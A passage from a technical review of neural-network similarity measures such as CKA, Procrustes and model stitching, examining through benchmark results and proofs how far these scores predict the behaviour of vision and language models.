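The difference in accuracy between two models does not show which inputs each gets wrong. Yellapragada's (2020) master's thesis, *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, compared the probabilities that models assign to each class. It used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move further apart.

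The correlation between CKA and this divergence was −0.75 for trained classifiers of seven designs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Networks with more similar representations tended to have more similar outputs, but many pairs with the same CKA had quite different divergences. Untrained networks did not follow this pattern because they gave every class nearly the same probability, so their outputs nearly matched regardless of their CKA.

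Yellapragada also trained agents to cross small grids. The correlation ranged from −0.46 to −0.92 depending on the grid sizes, and the slope of the relationship changed too, so a given CKA value did not correspond to a fixed difference in behaviour.

It is also easy to build networks that score as similar but behave differently. Yellapragada gave two networks the same frozen layers and trained only what came after them, one on correctly labelled cats and dogs and the other with the labels swapped. The CKA between the two networks was 0.99, but their outputs were almost exactly opposite.

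### Nineteen vision models

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader comparison, with 19 vision models and 20 sets of images. Seventeen sets show familiar objects, mostly in altered form, such as sketches, silhouettes or rotated photographs. The other three require models to make new distinctions between textures, flowers or faces.

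For each model and image set, they trained a linear readout on the layer before the output and recorded its answers to new images. They then compared the answers of every pair of models in about ten ways, including the class probabilities, the kinds of confusion, and which images each model got right. Cohen's kappa, for example, corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

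Suppose two models each classify 80% of images correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the images. If they actually do so on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

Finally, Bo and colleagues averaged these comparisons into one table of behavioural similarity for all pairs of models, then correlated it with the table from each representational measure.

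| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The three measures that depend on the overall arrangement of the inputs tracked behavior best. Linear predictivity tracked it badly because a regression on a trained network's activations can predict those of an untrained network quite well, although the two networks behave very differently.

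The behavioural measures all separated trained from untrained models clearly, with d-primes of at least 1.68. They barely separated convolutional networks from Transformers, with a best d-prime of 0.61. Among the representational measures, soft matching separated those two designs best, with a d-prime of 1.61. Wu and colleagues judged measures by how well they tell families of models apart, but these results show that a measure can do this well because it responds to differences that have little effect on behaviour.

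#### How much depends on the untrained models?

The study's list of trained networks and layers has 13 entries, so the other six of the 19 are apparently untrained. If so, 93 of the 171 pairs include at least one untrained network, and those pairs could account for most of the correlation.

Suppose behavioural similarity averages 0.8 for pairs of trained networks and 0.2 for all other pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. A measure that gave 1 to every trained pair and 0 to every other pair would correlate at 0.95 with behavioural similarity. Yet it would not show which trained networks behave alike, which is usually what a researcher wants to know.

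Procrustes had a d-prime of 3.73 for separating trained from untrained networks, while CCA had 0.57 and linear predictivity had 0.55. Ranking the measures by how well they track behaviour may largely reproduce this order. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on coarse distinctions and did not fully explore smaller ones, such as a change of random seed.

#### How much depends on the linear readout?

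Behaviour here means the answers of a newly trained readout, which may differ from the original model's. A linear readout can adapt to any rotation of a layer, so this definition gives little weight to what single units do. Bo and colleagues note that a sparse readout, which relies on only a few units, could change the ranking of the measures. Brains may use sparse readouts, so the results are a weaker guide for comparing models with brains.

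The choice of layer seems less important. Tables of similarity from layers 60% to 80% of the way through each network correlated at about 0.86 with those from the layer before the output.

### Networks that differ only in their seeds

The ReSi benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues leaves out untrained networks. Its two behavioural tests use ten networks that differ only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. One test correlates the distance between two networks' representations with the gap in their accuracy, and the other correlates it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence of their outputs.

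The table shows results for BERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter language model SmolLM2 on film reviews, and for ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The SmolLM2 values come from *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026). Positive numbers mean that more distant networks behaved more differently.

| Measure | BERT, accuracy | BERT, outputs | SmolLM2, accuracy | SmolLM2, outputs | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-18, outputs |
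|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| Matching units, partners may be shared | −0.33 | −0.01 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Linear regression | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

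Most of these correlations are far lower than those of Bo and colleagues, as we would expect if the untrained networks had raised theirs. Differences in behaviour are also smaller and harder to detect when only the seed varies. Matching units, which depends on each network's axes, did best of the six measures for ResNet-18's outputs and SmolLM2's accuracy, but failed for BERT.

Small differences between these numbers mean little. With 45 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant, and even that threshold is too low because each network appears in nine pairs. The large reversals are more informative. For example, the pairs of BERT networks that linear regression scored as most similar tended to have the largest gaps in accuracy.

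### Combining layers of the same network

The correlations may be weak partly because a single layer holds only part of what determines behaviour. Khandait and Gerken therefore combine several layers of each network before comparing two networks.

1. Take the centred Gram matrix of each chosen layer. Shrink it, then add $1/N$ to every entry, where $N$ is the number of inputs. With enough shrinking no entry is negative, and every row sums to 1.
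2. Treat each entry as the probability of stepping from one input to another. Similar inputs have higher probabilities.
3. Multiply the matrices of the chosen layers. An entry of the product is the probability of getting from one input to another by taking one step in each layer.
4. Compare the products for the two networks with the CKA formula.

With only one layer, the result is ordinary CKA, because centring removes the added constant and the shrinking does not affect CKA. With several layers, centring still removes the constant, leaving the product of the centred Gram matrices. Patterns that are strong in all the chosen layers therefore dominate the score even more than they dominate CKA.

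For SmolLM2, combining layers raised CKA's correlation with output differences from 0.52 to 0.66. With distance correlation, a relative of CKA that starts from distances between inputs, the figure rose from 0.57 to 0.74. For BERT, the combined CKA's correlation reached 0.43 for accuracy but fell from 0.48 to 0.40 for outputs. For ResNet-18, its correlation for accuracy was 0.17, compared with 0.36 for ordinary CKA.

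Khandait and Gerken also tried the benchmark on which Ding, Denain and Steinhardt had found almost no correlation. Combined CKA reached 0.41 on antonyms, where the best earlier measure had 0.24, and 0.20 on numbers, where the best had 0.12. (These are Spearman correlations. The paper's column headings for its two kinds of rank correlation appear to be swapped.)

Layers spread across the network worked best in the accuracy test, and the deepest layers worked best in the output test. If the researchers chose the layers using the same pairs they report results on, some of the improvement comes from that choice. The number of layers is also limited, because the product of many such matrices approaches a constant.

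### Do similar language models give the same answers?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main analysis covers 14 models, or 91 pairs. For each pair, they split the problems by whether the two models gave the same answer, then computed CKA for each part. CKA was 0.906 for problems with the same answer and 0.951 for problems with different answers. It was highest, at 0.959, for problems that both models got wrong.

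They also found higher CKA on problems that few models solved (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). Nearest-neighbour overlap was higher on the harder problems too. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

These results are evidence against treating a high CKA as a sign of agreement, but it is hard to conclude more from them. The number of problems in each part varies from pair to pair, so CKA's small-sample bias also varies. With 200 inputs and 3,000 independent random units, the expected CKA is about 0.94. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, so the bias is smaller, but it could still exceed the gap of 0.045 between the two parts. The bias is a less likely explanation for the gap between hard and easy problems, because those groups had similar sizes (201 and 224). But the mix of subjects may have differed between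 them, and a difference between subjects can dominate CKA.

Untrained models in the same study had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so here too models could have a high CKA without having learned anything.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly. On other models, the probe was 66% accurate, only slightly above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. The models seem to share a weak signal of correctness that has little effect on their answers, although other directions may carry the same information.

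*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) reports a smaller, contrary result from comparing languages within each model instead of comparing models. In two Qwen3 models, pairs of languages with more similar answers to multiple-choice questions also had more similar representations of translated sentences. The measure was cosine similarity, corrected for the similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other, and the analysis covered only some layers.

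### How similar models behave together

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied how language models act towards each other. They paired 23 models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, with each other and with themselves, which gave 276 pairs. The pairs played four cooperation games and did four creative tasks.

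In one game, a model thinks of a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and its partner has to guess the word. In another, each model decides how much money to put into a shared pot, which grows by 30% and is then divided equally. The researchers computed CKA separately, from the models' activations on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, and averaged it over all pairs of layers. They then fitted the regression

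$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{ij}+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the result when models $i$ and $j$ play together. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ account for how well each model does in general, so $\beta$ reflects what is specific to the pair.

Similar models cooperated better. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. An increase in CKA from 0 to 1 corresponded to a gain of 35% in the shared-pot game and 30% in a dollar-dividing game, but only 4.5% in a number-guessing game where the best strategy doesn't depend on the partner.

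In the creative tasks, the models shared ideas and then each wrote a final answer. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct answers, most clearly for haiku, but answer quality showed no consistent trend.

Potter and colleagues controlled for the gap between the two models' choices, because similar models making similar choices could explain the results. CKA remained a significant predictor in the shared-pot and dollar games, but not in the number-guessing game. The overall trends also held after controlling for differences in general ability. In a separate regression that accounted for model size, shared tokenizers, shared families and identical pairs, CKA was still the strongest predictor.

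This is good evidence that CKA can provide information about behaviour that a model's name and size do not. It does not show that similar representations cause cooperation, since overlap in training data could produce both. Similarity in the early third of the layers had the strongest association, which the researchers attribute to the models handling words and basic meanings in similar ways.

The lowest CKA in the study, 0.106, was between two Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Extreme activations could produce such a low score within one family, but the researchers did not test for them. They tried four variants of CKA and two ways of summarising the layers, and got similar results. They did not try Procrustes or any other kind of measure, so the study cannot show which measure predicts cooperation best.

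Potter and colleagues compared different pairs of models on the same text, while Usama and Chang compared the same pairs across different sets of problems. Their results point in opposite directions but do not contradict each other. CKA depends on how the inputs vary, so its values for different sets of inputs are not directly comparable.

### Is Procrustes enough by itself?

Procrustes had the best average for language models in the benchmarks of Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, and the highest correlation with behaviour among the vision models of Bo and colleagues. A reader could reasonably conclude from these first two large comparisons that researchers should report Procrustes and drop the other measures. In ReSi, it was in the top half of the measures in every domain. Procrustes is a sensible choice for someone who can report only one number and knows nothing else about the task.

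But Procrustes' advantage over CKA is small in both comparisons and disappears in others. Among networks that differ only in their seeds, CKA tracked outputs better than Procrustes for BERT, SmolLM2 and ResNet-18. For researchers who care most about differences in outputs, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for vision, distance correlation for language and RSA for graphs, but do not recommend Procrustes for any of them.

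Even the best correlation, 0.70, accounts for only about half of the variance in behavioural similarity (0.70² = 0.49), and that figure includes the untrained models. The Procrustes distance between two trained networks is therefore no substitute for comparing their outputs.

### Would several measures predict behaviour better?

None of the studies reviewed here tests whether several measures together predict behaviour better than the best single one. ReSi scores its 24 measures one at a time. Khandait and Gerken combine layers but use only one measure. Wu and colleagues combine seven measures but judge the result by how well it separates families of models.

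The possible gain depends on how much the measures overlap. If two measures have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with behaviour and $r_{12}$ with each other, the best weighted sum of the two has a correlation $R$ with behaviour, where

$$R^2=\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

Procrustes has a correlation of 0.70 with behaviour, and CKA has a correlation of 0.66. If the two measures correlated with each other at 0.58, the average Bo and colleagues found between representational measures, combining them would raise the correlation with behaviour from 0.70 to 0.77. A correlation of 0.9 between them is more plausible because both are built from the same Gram matrices, and the combination would then reach only 0.703. A measure less similar to Procrustes could add more, but only if it captured something relevant to behaviour that Procrustes missed.

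A fair test would fit the weights on some models and check the predictions on others. Holding out pairs of models would not be enough, because the same model appears in many pairs and the weights could overfit to it.

None of these studies tests activation sparsity in this way either. The closest evidence comes from three statistics in ReSi that, like sparsity, describe one representation at a time. For each statistic, Klabunde and colleagues use the difference between two networks' values as a distance. One of them, uniformity, measures how evenly a network spreads its inputs over the available directions. The difference in uniformity had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy gaps for BERT, the highest of all 24 measures, but −0.34 with output differences for ResNet-18. Researchers could test differences in sparsity the same way. It is an open question whether these would track how models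 behave, and the answer may depend on whether the readout uses a few units or many.

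## What can a similarity score imply about function in theory?

Correlations between similarity scores and behaviour change from one set of networks to another, so only a proof can establish what a given score guarantees for a new pair.

A readout is any rule that turns a layer's activations into an answer, such as a probe or the network's own later layers. Let $L_V(X,t)$ be the lowest error on task $t$ that any readout from a permitted set $V$ can reach using representation $X$. For a similarity measure $m$ and a set of tasks $T$, the open problem is to find

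$$\Delta_m(s)=\max_{m(X,Y)\ge s}\;\max_{t\in T}\;\big|L_V(X,t)-L_V(Y,t)\big|$$

The largest possible difference in usefulness between two representations that score at least $s$ depends on the similarity measure, the permitted readouts and the tasks. Researchers can calculate it only in special cases. Even a full solution would cover only what could be read from the two layers, not what each network's later layers do with it.

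### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the role of the permitted readouts explicit. Ordinary information theory counts everything about a label $Y$ that an observer with unlimited computing power could work out from a representation $Z$. Usable information counts only what readouts in $V$ can extract:

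$$I_V(Z\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid Z),\qquad H_V(Y\mid Z)=\min_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Y\mid Z)\big]$$

$H_V(Y\mid Z)$ is the lowest average loss that a permitted readout can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $Z$. $H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest average loss it can reach without activations as input, when its predictions can be based only on how common each label is.

Toy network C, whose two units separate animals from vehicles and small things from large ones, shows how much the choice of $V$ matters. Suppose the task is to separate the cat and the truck from the dog and the car. The cat and truck have centred activations (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the dog and car have (1, −2) and (−1, 2). No straight line separates the two pairs, and the best linear readout can only guess, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. A readout that can multiply the two units classifies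 every image correctly, so the information usable by that readout is 1 bit. Network A has 1 bit of usable information with either readout, because its unit 2 minus its unit 3 is positive for the cat and truck and negative for the other two. For this task, A and C are equally useful to a readout that can multiply, but A is more useful to a linear one.

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds any information about the label once the other is known. They call them representationally similar if the same holds for information about the whole input, and they prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity on every task whose labels depend only on the input.

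1. Suppose an observer who has $Z_1$ learns nothing more about the input $X$ from $Z_2$.
2. The label is a function of the input, $Y=f(X)$.
3. Anything new that $Z_2$ revealed about $Y$ would also be new information about $X$, which step 1 rules out.
4. The same argument works with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ exchanged.

When readouts are restricted to a set of maps $V$, a similar result holds if a map $\psi$ in $V$ turns $Z_1$ exactly into $Z_2$. Any permitted readout $h$ of $Z_2$ then gives the same outputs as $h(\psi(Z_1))$. For $h(\psi(\cdot))$ to be a permitted readout of $Z_1$, $V$ must be closed under composition, as the set of linear maps is.

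However, two networks can perform a task equally well without having similar representations. A network that keeps only A's unit 1 separates animals from vehicles as well as A does, even though it cannot tell the cat from the dog. The same reasoning applies to fine and coarse labels, since two representations with the same information about 100 classes must also have the same information about 20 groups of those classes.

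### From a perfect score to a score of 0.9

"Similar" in these theorems means exactly equivalent, as Almudévar and Ortega say in a footnote. It is fairly easy to work out what exact equivalence under each measure implies about linear readouts on the inputs a researcher has measured.

| Measure with a perfect score | Relation between the representations | Consequence for linear readouts |
|---|---|---|
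| Soft matching, equal widths | Same units in a different order | Same outputs with the weights reordered |
| Procrustes or CKA | Rotated or reflected copy, up to overall scale | Same outputs with weights of the same total size, up to that scale |
| CCA, equal numbers of dimensions | Invertible linear map | Same outputs, possibly with much larger weights |
| Linear predictivity of Y from X | Y is a linear function of X | X supports every readout of Y, but Y may not support every readout of X |
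| RSA with rank correlation | Same order of distances | No guarantee |

As the last row shows, two representations can have a rank correlation of 1 between their distances and still differ in what a linear readout can separate. For example, three inputs at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line have distances of 1, 2 and 3. If a second representation places the same inputs at the corners of a triangle, with corresponding distances of 1, 2 and 2.5, the order is unchanged and the rank correlation is 1. A linear readout with a single threshold can separate any corner of the triangle from the other two, but it cannot separate the middle point of the line from both ends.

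Imperfect scores are much less informative. Deleting a weak component, as in the earlier examples, can leave linear predictivity at 1 in one direction and 0.999 in the other. If a task depends only on that component, a linear readout of the remaining components can do no better than chance. The same construction works for Procrustes and CKA. So if $V$ contains all linear readouts and $T$ all tasks, $\Delta_m(s)$ takes its maximum value for every score $s$ below 1.

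A useful guarantee therefore has to average over tasks or limit how strongly a readout can amplify weak patterns.

### CKA as average agreement between decoders

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that the CKA between two centred representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same $M$ inputs is an average over tasks.

1. A task is a vector $z$ with one target value per input, such as 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles.
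2. Choose readout weights $w$ for $X$ that maximise $\frac1M z^{\mathsf T}Xw-\frac12w^{\mathsf T}Gw$. The first term rewards a match with the target, and the matrix $G$ sets the penalty on the weights.
3. The solution is $w=\frac1M G^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}z$, so the decoded signal is $Xw=K_Xz$, where $K_X=\frac1M XG^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}$.
4. Do the same for $Y$ to get weights $v$ and a signal $K_Yz$. The dot product of the two signals is $z^{\mathsf T}K_XK_Yz$.
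5. Average over random tasks in which the targets of different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The result is $\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)$.

If $G$ penalises only the squared weights, $K_X$ is a multiple of the Gram matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw,Yv\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Yv\rVert^2}}$$

We can calculate each task's contribution for toy networks A and C. The table gives the strength of the decoded signal for three targets of length 1, using the plain Gram matrices.

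| Task | Strength in A | Strength in C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or vehicles | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Small or large | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| Cat and truck, or dog and car | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 96, which gives the CKA of 0.36 found earlier. Yet linear readouts of both networks solve the first two tasks perfectly. Much of the gap between 0.36 and a perfect score of 1 comes from differences in the strength of the decoded signals, which a readout with larger weights could remove.

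Penalising the size of the decoded signal instead of the weights gives ordinary least squares. For layers of equal width, the average agreement is then the mean squared correlation from CCA. The choice of penalty can reverse a comparison, as it does for A and C and for the earlier example in which a representation lost 20 weak components of its 21.

| Pair | Penalty on weights (CKA) | Least squares |
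|---|---|---|
| Networks A and C | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Original and copy without twenty components | 0.999 | 0.22 |

In the second pair, the strong component has 100 times the variance of each weak one. With a penalty on the weights, the decoded signal therefore consists mostly of the strong pattern for almost any target, and the two decoders agree because the output of each depends little on the task. Least squares recovers all 21 patterns from the original but only one from the copy. Ridge regression has an adjustable penalty and lies between these two cases. Apart from scale, the weights assumed in CKA are those of ridge regression with an extremely large penalty, so CKA is a poor guide to what a lightly penalised probe can find.

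The average also depends on the tasks. If the targets are uncorrelated across inputs, two nearly identical photographs of a cat get unrelated labels, which real tasks rarely require. The general formula for the average is $\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_zK_Y)$, where $K_z=\mathbb{E}[zz^{\mathsf T}]$ describes which inputs tend to have similar targets. If the only task is to separate animals from vehicles, the normalised agreement between A and C rises from 0.36 to 1.

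In *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025) used one person's responses to 1,000 photographs in visual area V4 as decoding targets to compare 56 trained and untrained networks and other people's brain scans. In two-dimensional maps of the trained networks, the clusters resembled those from CKA. This gives some support for using CKA when the relevant tasks are unknown.

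A researcher can also look for the task on which two representations agree least. For targets $z$ of length 1, the best and worst values of $z^{\mathsf T}K_XK_Yz$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac12(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X)$. For A and C, these are 64 and 0. When Harvey and colleagues found the worst target for V4 and the image classifier AlexNet, it seemed to sort the photographs partly by colour or content. Unlike the average, such a target gives a researcher a specific difference to investigate.

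### What Procrustes distance limits

Procrustes distance does not equal an average over decoders, but it does constrain one. Scale both representations to size 1 and set the penalty so that $K_X=XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $K_Y=YY^{\mathsf T}$. Let $s$ be the aligned cosine and $\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw-Yv\rVert^2$ the average squared distance between the decoded signals, over the same random tasks as before. The bounds in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* then simplify to

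$$\frac{4(1-s)^2}{R}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw-Yv\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{4(1-s^2)}{R}$$

$R$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the two Gram matrices differ, and is always at least 2. A small Procrustes distance therefore implies that the decoded signals are close on average. When $R$ is large, the decoded signals can also be close on average even though the Procrustes distance is large. For example, two representations with nothing in common, each spread evenly over 100 directions, have the largest possible Procrustes distance, but the average squared distance between their decoded signals is only 0.02.

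It is that small because the signals are small, with an average squared length of 0.01. This also makes the upper bound weak. If we know only that $R$ is at least 2, the bound falls below 0.02 only when the aligned cosine exceeds 0.995, so a cosine of 0.9 guarantees nothing for these representations. Knowing $R$ would tighten the bound, but calculating $R$ requires both Gram matrices, and with those we could calculate the average distance directly. The result explains how the two measures are related, but it has little use as a practical test.

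### Joining one network to another

Model stitching tests function more directly. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple layer, usually linear, and trains only that layer. If the combined network is as accurate as the one that supplied the later layers, researchers have often concluded that the two layers hold similar information.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a guarantee for imperfect similarity that limits how sensitive the later layers can be. Let $E_2$ be the second network's own mean squared error and $E_{12}$ the error after stitching the first network into it with the best linear stitch. Their bound is equivalent to

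$$\sqrt{E_{12}}\;\le\;\sqrt{E_2}+\kappa\sqrt{A}$$

Here $A$ is the mean squared error of a linear regression that predicts the second network's layer from the first network's. The constant $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a difference between two sets of activations. Because $A$ is the variance that linear predictivity leaves unexplained, a researcher cannot directly substitute a CKA score for it, even though Insulla and colleagues describe the result in terms of kernel alignment. The squared Procrustes distance per input, without rescaling, can replace $A$ because a rotation is a linear map, so its error is at least $A$.

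The guarantee is informative only when scores are very high. Suppose the second layer has a total variance of 100, its network's output is a number between 0 and 1 with a typical error of 0.2, and $\kappa$ is 1. With linear predictivity of 0.9, $A$ is 10 and the bound on the typical error is about 3.4, although no error can exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only when predictivity is above about 0.994, and a larger $\kappa$ raises that threshold. Low predictivity doesn't imply that stitching will fail, since the later layers may ignore whatever the regression misses.

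#### Why both directions matter

Stitching a layer into the position of the next layer of the same network is easy if the stitch is flexible enough, because the network already contains the required map. Stitching in the reverse direction may be impossible, because the later layer may have discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore use the worse of the two directions as their score. They trained stitches for 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers and found that stitching often succeeded in one direction but failed in the other. When each layer explained nearly all of the variance in the other, almost all pairs kept at least 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity did too, which the theory allows.

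They also argue that perfect stitching in both directions proves that two representations hold the same information about a task. This doesn't follow, because their proof assumes that equal loss means the same information. Suppose two networks each label 90% of inputs correctly in a two-class task and make independent errors. Each can stitch perfectly into the other, since the losses are equal. But the networks disagree on 18% of inputs, and seeing both predictions gives about 0.21 bits more information about the label than seeing only one. Their theorem that representational similarity is sufficient does not depend on this step.

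#### Successful stitches between unrelated networks

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when the networks use different information. They trained one classifier to recognise digits by shape and another to recognise background colours, then stitched them on images where digit and colour always matched. The colour network's early layers were compatible with the shape network's later layers at every position tested.

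Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images. In another test, they replaced the early layers with random vectors grouped into one noisy cluster per class.

| Source of the early activations | Network that supplied the later layers | Stitched accuracy | That network's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
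| Network trained on plain colours | Greyscale digit classifier | 100% | 99.0% |
| Random clusters | ImageNet classifier, from the fourth block | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | Birdsong classifier, last layer only | 88.4% | 78.0% |

They think the stitches succeeded largely because the activations were already well clustered, so a simple layer could send each cluster to a different output. Adding noise to the random clusters lowered the accuracy, as this explanation predicts. A network could even be stitched to itself with every label shifted by one, so that it classified a 0 as a 1, with little or no loss of accuracy at the later layers.

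The birdsong result has a simple mathematical explanation. Insulla and colleagues prove that when everything after the stitch is linear, the stitched error equals the error the first network could reach with its own linear readout. Stitching at the last layer therefore tests only the first network.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a good linear map. Smith and colleagues stitched a standard ImageNet classifier into the last layer of one trained on images with altered textures, and reached 74.3% accuracy against a baseline of 60.2%. Stitching in the opposite direction gave only 49.2% against a baseline of 76.1%, which they attribute mainly to the weaker performance of the classifier trained on altered textures.

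Some of these tests are artificial, since the stitch learned a task that the later layers had never performed. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the criticism but propose a fix. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations nearly match those for the real image. They then train the stitch to reproduce what the second network computes from these artificial images. If the second network responds to a difference that barely affects the first network's activations, the stitch learns the wrong correspondence and does badly on ordinary test images.

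The repaired test gave much lower similarity for networks trained to use different cues. It also gave lower similarity between ordinary classifiers and ones trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors. Athanasiadis and colleagues had no independent measure of the true similarity, so they judged the method partly by whether its results matched intuition. The test's results also depend on whether the stitch has to match the second network's outputs, its activations at the stitch, or those in all its later hidden layers.

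### The same function with different representations

Conversely, networks that compute the same function need not have similar representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function. Such a network computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, and its hidden representation is $W_1x$. Like the readout weights discussed earlier, $W_2$ can cancel any invertible stretching or rotation of the hidden layer. The hidden layer can also carry input information that the task does not need, as long as $W_2$ cancels its effect on the output. Braun and colleagues prove that the hidden layer can therefore arrange the inputs in almost any way. In one example, a network had learned a hierarchy of items, and its hidden representations formed the outline of an elephant when plotted with multidimensional scaling.

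They then asked which further requirements would fix the arrangement. Low error on a second dataset does not. Neither does resistance to random noise in the inputs, because that noise adds a loss proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, which depends only on the function. Noise in the weights is different. With suitable noise levels for the two layers and $P$ training inputs, the expected loss is

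$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\Big)+\text{constant}$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. The best solution now has to keep both the hidden activations and the output weights small. Suppose a network with one hidden unit must turn an input of 1 into an output of 4. The pairs of weights (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) all work, but their squares sum to 17, 8 and 17, so only (2, 2) is best. In a larger network, the same pressure removes stretching and irrelevant activity but leaves the hidden layer free to rotate, since rotation doesn't change either size. All the best solutions have the same Gram matrix, so CKA between any two of them is 1.

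Minimizing the sum of all squared weights also fixes the Gram matrix, but generally at a different value. The two values coincide if the inputs have equal variance in every direction. Otherwise, two networks that compute the same function can differ under RSA because they satisfy different constraints, each of which allows only one Gram matrix.

These constraints let us infer a representation from a function, but the reverse inference still fails. If $W_2W_1$ has the singular value decomposition $USV^{\mathsf T}$, the Gram matrix of the solution with the smallest weights is $X^{\mathsf T}VSV^{\mathsf T}X$. This Gram matrix does not depend on $U$, which determines what each output does, so swapping two outputs changes the function but leaves the Gram matrix the same.

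Braun and colleagues also compared networks while moving them at random among solutions to the same task. Linear predictivity depended more on the type of solution than on whether two networks computed the same function, because a hidden layer with irrelevant activity can predict a minimal one but not vice versa.

Proofs for nonlinear networks are less complete, but their representations can also change while their function stays the same. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered its activations for 1,024 images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels stayed the same for the whole training set. In other tests, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added units with no outgoing weights. These changes didn't affect the function, but they all made accuracy fall faster when the weights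 were noisy. Duplication did the least harm because the copies average out some of the noise. It is still unknown how strongly ordinary training pushes large networks towards the constrained solutions.

### Sparsity and pictures

No comparable theorem seems to link the activation sparsity of two networks to the similarity of their functions, and the results for linear networks suggest that none can hold without further assumptions. Even under weight noise, the hidden layer can rotate freely, which can change its sparsity completely, as in the Hadamard example. ReLU networks do not allow arbitrary rotations, but adding units with no outgoing weights can greatly raise or lower the measured sparsity without changing the output.

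Exact zeros in a network's activations show which units it could do without for a given input. If only ten units respond, removing all the others cannot change the output. We cannot infer from this whether another network with ten active units gives the same output.

Two-dimensional plots give no general guarantee about function either, as the elephant examples show. But if a straight line separates two groups of dots in a PCA plot, a linear readout of the full layer can separate the same inputs, because the plot's coordinates are weighted sums of the units' activations. If the groups overlap, a linear readout may still separate them using components outside the plot. Separation in a t-SNE or UMAP plot does not support the same inference, because those coordinates are not linear functions of the activations.

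## How should a comparison with several measures be designed and reported?

A similarity score guarantees little about what a network does, so researchers have to decide which scores to report and how much to conclude from them. In a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, Alex Williams argued that it is too much to expect one number to capture how alike two brains are, or how closely a model resembles a recording. Williams wants neuroscientists to report several measures, and criticises ranking models on a single leaderboard and publishing new measures that barely differ from existing ones. The essay draws an analogy with kidney research in the 1960s, when scientists found that species with a thicker inner kidney produce more concentrated urine. That correlation mattered only because it pointed to how kidneys concentrate urine.

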